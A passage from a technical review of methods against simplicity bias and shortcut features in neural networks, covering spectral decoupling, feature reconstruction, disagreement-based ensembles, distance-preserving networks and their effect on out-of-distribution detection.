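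The gains did not carry over to language. Yunis trained sets of six small transformers on simple stories and tested them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. Separately trained models had an average loss of 7.68, and five versions of the CKA penalty gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72. He also tried rewarding the models for making different predictions, and putting more weight on words that earlier models had predicted wrongly or with little confidence. These variants had losses between 7.65 and 7.69, all within the margin of error. The chapter's introduction says that the benefits extend to language modelling, but the results support this only for plain ensembles, which Yunis reports did better than a single larger model.

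His explanation is that training satisfied the penalty without changing what the models did. Their activations became less similar, but the gradients of the prediction loss stayed as similar as before. Predicting the next word also uses much more of a model's capacity than sorting pictures into ten classes, which leaves less room for a different solution.

Other methods give extra weight to examples that an earlier network got wrong. Yunis notes that on MNIST-CIFAR the first network makes no mistakes, so there is nothing to reweight.

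### Keeping the logits small

The methods so far need several networks. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a change to the loss of a single one, called spectral decoupling. It drops the usual penalty on large weights and penalises large logits instead. For a network with two classes and a single logit a, whose sign gives the prediction, the loss for each example is

cross-entropy + (λ/2) × a²

To keep the gradient from fading, the penalty stops the margin from growing beyond the value m where

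1/(1 + e^m) = λm

With λ = 0.1, this margin is about 1.6, or 84% confidence. The example still has about 16% of its full influence on the cross-entropy gradient, compared with 0.7% at a margin of 5.

At a margin of 1.6, however, the gradient of the penalty exactly cancels the gradient of the cross-entropy. If the simple feature alone can give every example this margin, the network can minimize the loss without learning any other feature. Yunis similarly objects that the method needs data in which no single simple feature predicts the label perfectly.

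The penalty did work on the two curved groups of points described earlier. The network learned the curved boundary again, even though a straight line separated the groups. A likely reason is that the new loss is lowest when all the margins are equal, and a straight boundary gives nearby and distant points different margins. To equalize them, the network had to use the second direction as well.

The main test used coloured digits, and the network had to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a network using only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images.

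| Training | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.1% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, grey images | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation, which searches for the kind of invariant classifier discussed earlier, requires each image to be labelled with its environment, while spectral decoupling does not. But the researchers chose the settings of all these methods using the test images, which a developer facing an unknown shift wouldn't have.

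They also tested the networks on coloured images with no digit. Both the ordinary network and the one with spectral decoupling followed the colour and were right only 9.4% of the time. The entropy of the predictions, which is zero when a network is certain, was 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.41 with spectral decoupling. The ordinary network was thus completely confident when only the shortcut was present, while the lower confidence with spectral decoupling gave some sign that part of the evidence was missing. A confidence-based detector could use that sign, although they didn't test one.

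On CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures, spectral decoupling raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This required a modified penalty with four settings, two for each hair colour.

### Rebuilding the representation from the logits

Addepalli and colleagues start from their hypothesis that a network's representation contains many copies of the simple feature and few of the complex one. Their remedy, the feature reconstruction regulariser, adds a small helper that tries to rebuild the activations h from the logits. The loss becomes

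cross-entropy + λ × ‖h − T(logits)‖

where T is the helper, which trains together with the last layer. If the logits depend on colour alone, the helper can rebuild the colour units but not the shape units, so the loss stays high.

The way the method measures the error matters. In the version they analyse, only the largest error among the activations counts, so nine badly rebuilt copies of colour cost no more than one. Take the earlier example with nine colour units and one shape unit, where the ordinary last layer computed 1.8 × colour + 0.2 × shape. Addepalli and colleagues prove, for a simple distribution of this kind, that the new penalty gives the two features equal total weight. At the same overall scale, the score is

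colour + shape

A typical positive example still scores 2. If its shape changes to that of the other class, the score drops to 0 and the confidence to 50%. With the ordinary last layer, the score would have been 1.6.

The method has three stages. First, the network trains as usual. Then the last layer trains again with the penalty while the other layers stay fixed. Finally, the other layers train with the penalty while the last layer stays fixed. Fixing the last layer in this stage keeps the network from lowering the penalty by representing only the digit, since such a representation would be very easy to rebuild.

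On the ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, the original network classified 51.9% of photographs correctly when the digit gave it no information. The second stage raised this to 59.1% and the third to 68.1%. Accuracy reached only 62.1% when the researchers let all the layers change in the third stage. Unlike ordinary last-layer retraining, the method did not require images with shuffled digits.

The full method also improved the earlier layers. When a new last layer was fitted on images with shuffled digits, accuracy was 77.4% after the full method, up from 65.1% before it. A network trained on such images from the start reached 88.5%.

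Yunis considers the design, with its separate branches for the digit and the photograph, too specific to this task to scale. But Addepalli and colleagues also tested the method on DomainBed, a benchmark in which networks are trained on several sources of images and tested on a new one. Average accuracy over five collections rose from 63.3% to 66.8%. Accuracy rose by 8 points on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, and hardly at all on VLCS.

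### Penalising agreement with a simple model

A different penalty uses a deliberately simple model as a guide to what the main network should not depend on. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, first train the simple model and then train the main network with the loss

cross-entropy + λ × I(main output; simple output | label)

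The second term is conditional mutual information, which measures how much one output helps predict the other once the label is known. Conditioning on the label is necessary because two accurate models always agree to some extent.

Suppose the simple model uses colour and is right 90% of the time. A main network that copied it would make the same mistakes and have a penalty of 0.47 bits. If the main network instead used shape and was always right, the penalty would be zero, because its output would contain no information beyond the label.

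The penalty becomes much weaker when the simple feature predicts the label perfectly, as the digit does in MNIST-CIFAR. A simple model that follows the digit predicts the same class for every image with a given label, so the mutual information conditional on the label is zero whatever the main network does. The penalty can then affect training only through something that varies within a class, such as a logit that is larger for clearly written digits.

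### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled images

In the MNIST-CIFAR training images, the digit and the vehicle always correspond to the same label. Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled images from the new setting to supply cases where they correspond to different labels.

DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), trains one network with several last layers, called heads. All the heads must classify the training images correctly, but their predictions on the unlabelled images should be statistically independent. If the unlabelled images pair digits and vehicles at random, two heads can meet both requirements if one uses the digit and the other uses the vehicle. A few labelled images are then enough to choose the better head.

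D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), trains networks one after another. Each new network must agree with the label on the training images and disagree with its predecessor on the unlabelled ones. With two classes, the extra loss is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the old and new networks assign to the first class. Suppose the old network sees a 0 with a truck and says "automobile" with a probability of 0.99. If the new network gives the same answer with the same probability, the loss is 3.92. If it gives "automobile" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 0.02. The only feature that can produce this answer while still fitting the training images is the vehicle.

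When two networks rely on different features, disagreement between them is a warning sign of distribution shift, as it was for the Bayesian model with two rules. *Agree to Disagree* reports that its method improves OOD detection, among other benefits. The experiments by Morwani and colleagues, by Addepalli and colleagues, and in *Gradient Starvation* measured accuracy and robustness, but not OOD detection.

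D-BAT and DivDis both need a sample of the shifted images in advance, a drawback Yunis also raises. They therefore don't help with a shift that nobody has seen yet. A developer who has a sample could instead train a classifier to tell the old images from the new, but D-BAT and DivDis also produce a network that may classify the new images correctly.

### Keeping different inputs apart

Other researchers don't try to make the output use more features. They try to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps OOD inputs onto the same activations as ID inputs, so that a detector that reads the activations can still notice a change. A common way to do this is a two-sided limit on distances, known as a bi-Lipschitz constraint. For any two inputs x and x′, it requires

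L₁ × |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ × |x − x′|

where h gives the activations, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit stops different inputs from landing on the same point. The upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) combines residual connections with spectral normalisation to preserve differences between inputs. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation scales down each weight matrix so that it can't stretch any distance by more than a chosen factor. If g multiplies distances by at most c < 1, the block multiplies them by between 1 − c and 1 + c. The network can't lose a difference between two inputs, because the outputs of g differ by less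 than the inputs do and so can't cancel the difference that the residual connection passes on.

The guarantee weakens as blocks are added. With c = 0.9, it allows one block to shrink a distance to a tenth of its original size. It allows eight blocks, as in a ResNet-18, to shrink the distance to a hundred-millionth or stretch it 170-fold. A smaller c gives a stronger guarantee but also restricts what the network can learn.

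The guarantee also assumes that each block's output has as many dimensions as its input, whereas image networks reduce the number. An MNIST-CIFAR image has 6,144 numbers and the final representation of a ResNet-18 has 512. A linear layer between the two would ignore at least 5,632 directions completely, and nonlinear layers can't give every input a different representation either. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) found serious flaws in the theory for networks used in practice. Such networks may still preserve many of the differences between real images, but spectral normalisation doesn't ensure this.

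Even a perfect guarantee would apply to pixel distances between images, which often have little to do with what the images show. Two photographs of automobiles can differ as much in their pixels as a photograph of an automobile and one of a truck. A network that preserved these distances would keep the information about the vehicle, but a truck next to a 0 might not stand out from the automobiles in the training data. A small feature, such as the chest tube in an X-ray, changes few pixels, so the lower limit does little to preserve it.

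Reconstruction losses have a similar weakness. They add a decoder D that tries to rebuild the image from the activations:

cross-entropy + λ × |x − D(h)|²

A network trained to rebuild the image from its activations can't keep the reconstruction loss low if it discards large parts of the image. But a feature that covers 1% of the pixels typically accounts for only about 1% of the error, so blurring it out barely raises the loss. Even if the activations retain a feature, the output can still ignore it. The regulariser of Addepalli and colleagues instead rebuilds the activations from the logits, which pushes the logits to retain more of the information in the activations.

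The invertible networks of Jacobsen and colleagues are the extreme case, since they keep all the information in the input but their logits can still ignore most of it. Distance-preserving networks can therefore help a detector that uses activations, but they don't guarantee that confidence will reflect the information they keep.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) proposes a method that avoids retraining. It uses measures of neural collapse to find an intermediate layer in an existing network that still responds to differences between inputs. A probability model fitted to that layer's activations is then used to judge how unusual a new input is. Jimenez and Katzfuss report that this detects OOD inputs as well as or better than methods that constrain distances during training.

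This fits the earlier results for surgery videos. It also means that ordinary training often leaves enough information in the middle of the network to detect a shift. But a detector can't recover a feature that its chosen layer has already lost, and the best layer still depends on what has changed.

### The cost of using every feature

A network that uses more features will also use more spurious ones. *Gradient Starvation* discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to play chess or learn to follow the arrows, and both fit the book perfectly. The paper argues that learning the arrows is a problem only if the network fails to learn chess as well.

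Learning both features helps only if the network relies on the reliable one when they conflict. The network trained with spectral decoupling had learned both colour and shape, and it classified 68.4% of the test digits correctly. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. The difference of 4.6 points is roughly the accuracy lost by still using colour after it had become misleading.

Keeping more features does more harm when more of them are spurious. Suppose a classifier of swans and bears gives equal weight to shape, colour and background, and is shown a black swan on grass. Shape indicates a swan, but colour and background indicate a bear, so the classifier labels the picture a bear. A classifier that used only shape would be right. If the three features always indicate the same animal in the training pictures, those pictures can't show which feature to trust, so someone has to supply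 that knowledge or collect pictures in which the features indicate different animals.

Ignoring weak features can also be useful. *Gradient Starvation* argues that if the strongest features still hold in the test data, leaving out the weaker ones protects the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Training a network away from the features it would otherwise use can also make it less accurate, as in the 3-point loss of average accuracy on CelebA and the rising validation error in Yunis's later rounds. Addepalli and colleagues leave open how their method would behave if the representation contained many features irrelevant to the task.

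Keeping more features also makes a detector more prone to false alarms. If a network responds to the background, lighting and camera as well as the animal, the detector can flag more changes, including many that don't affect the right answer.
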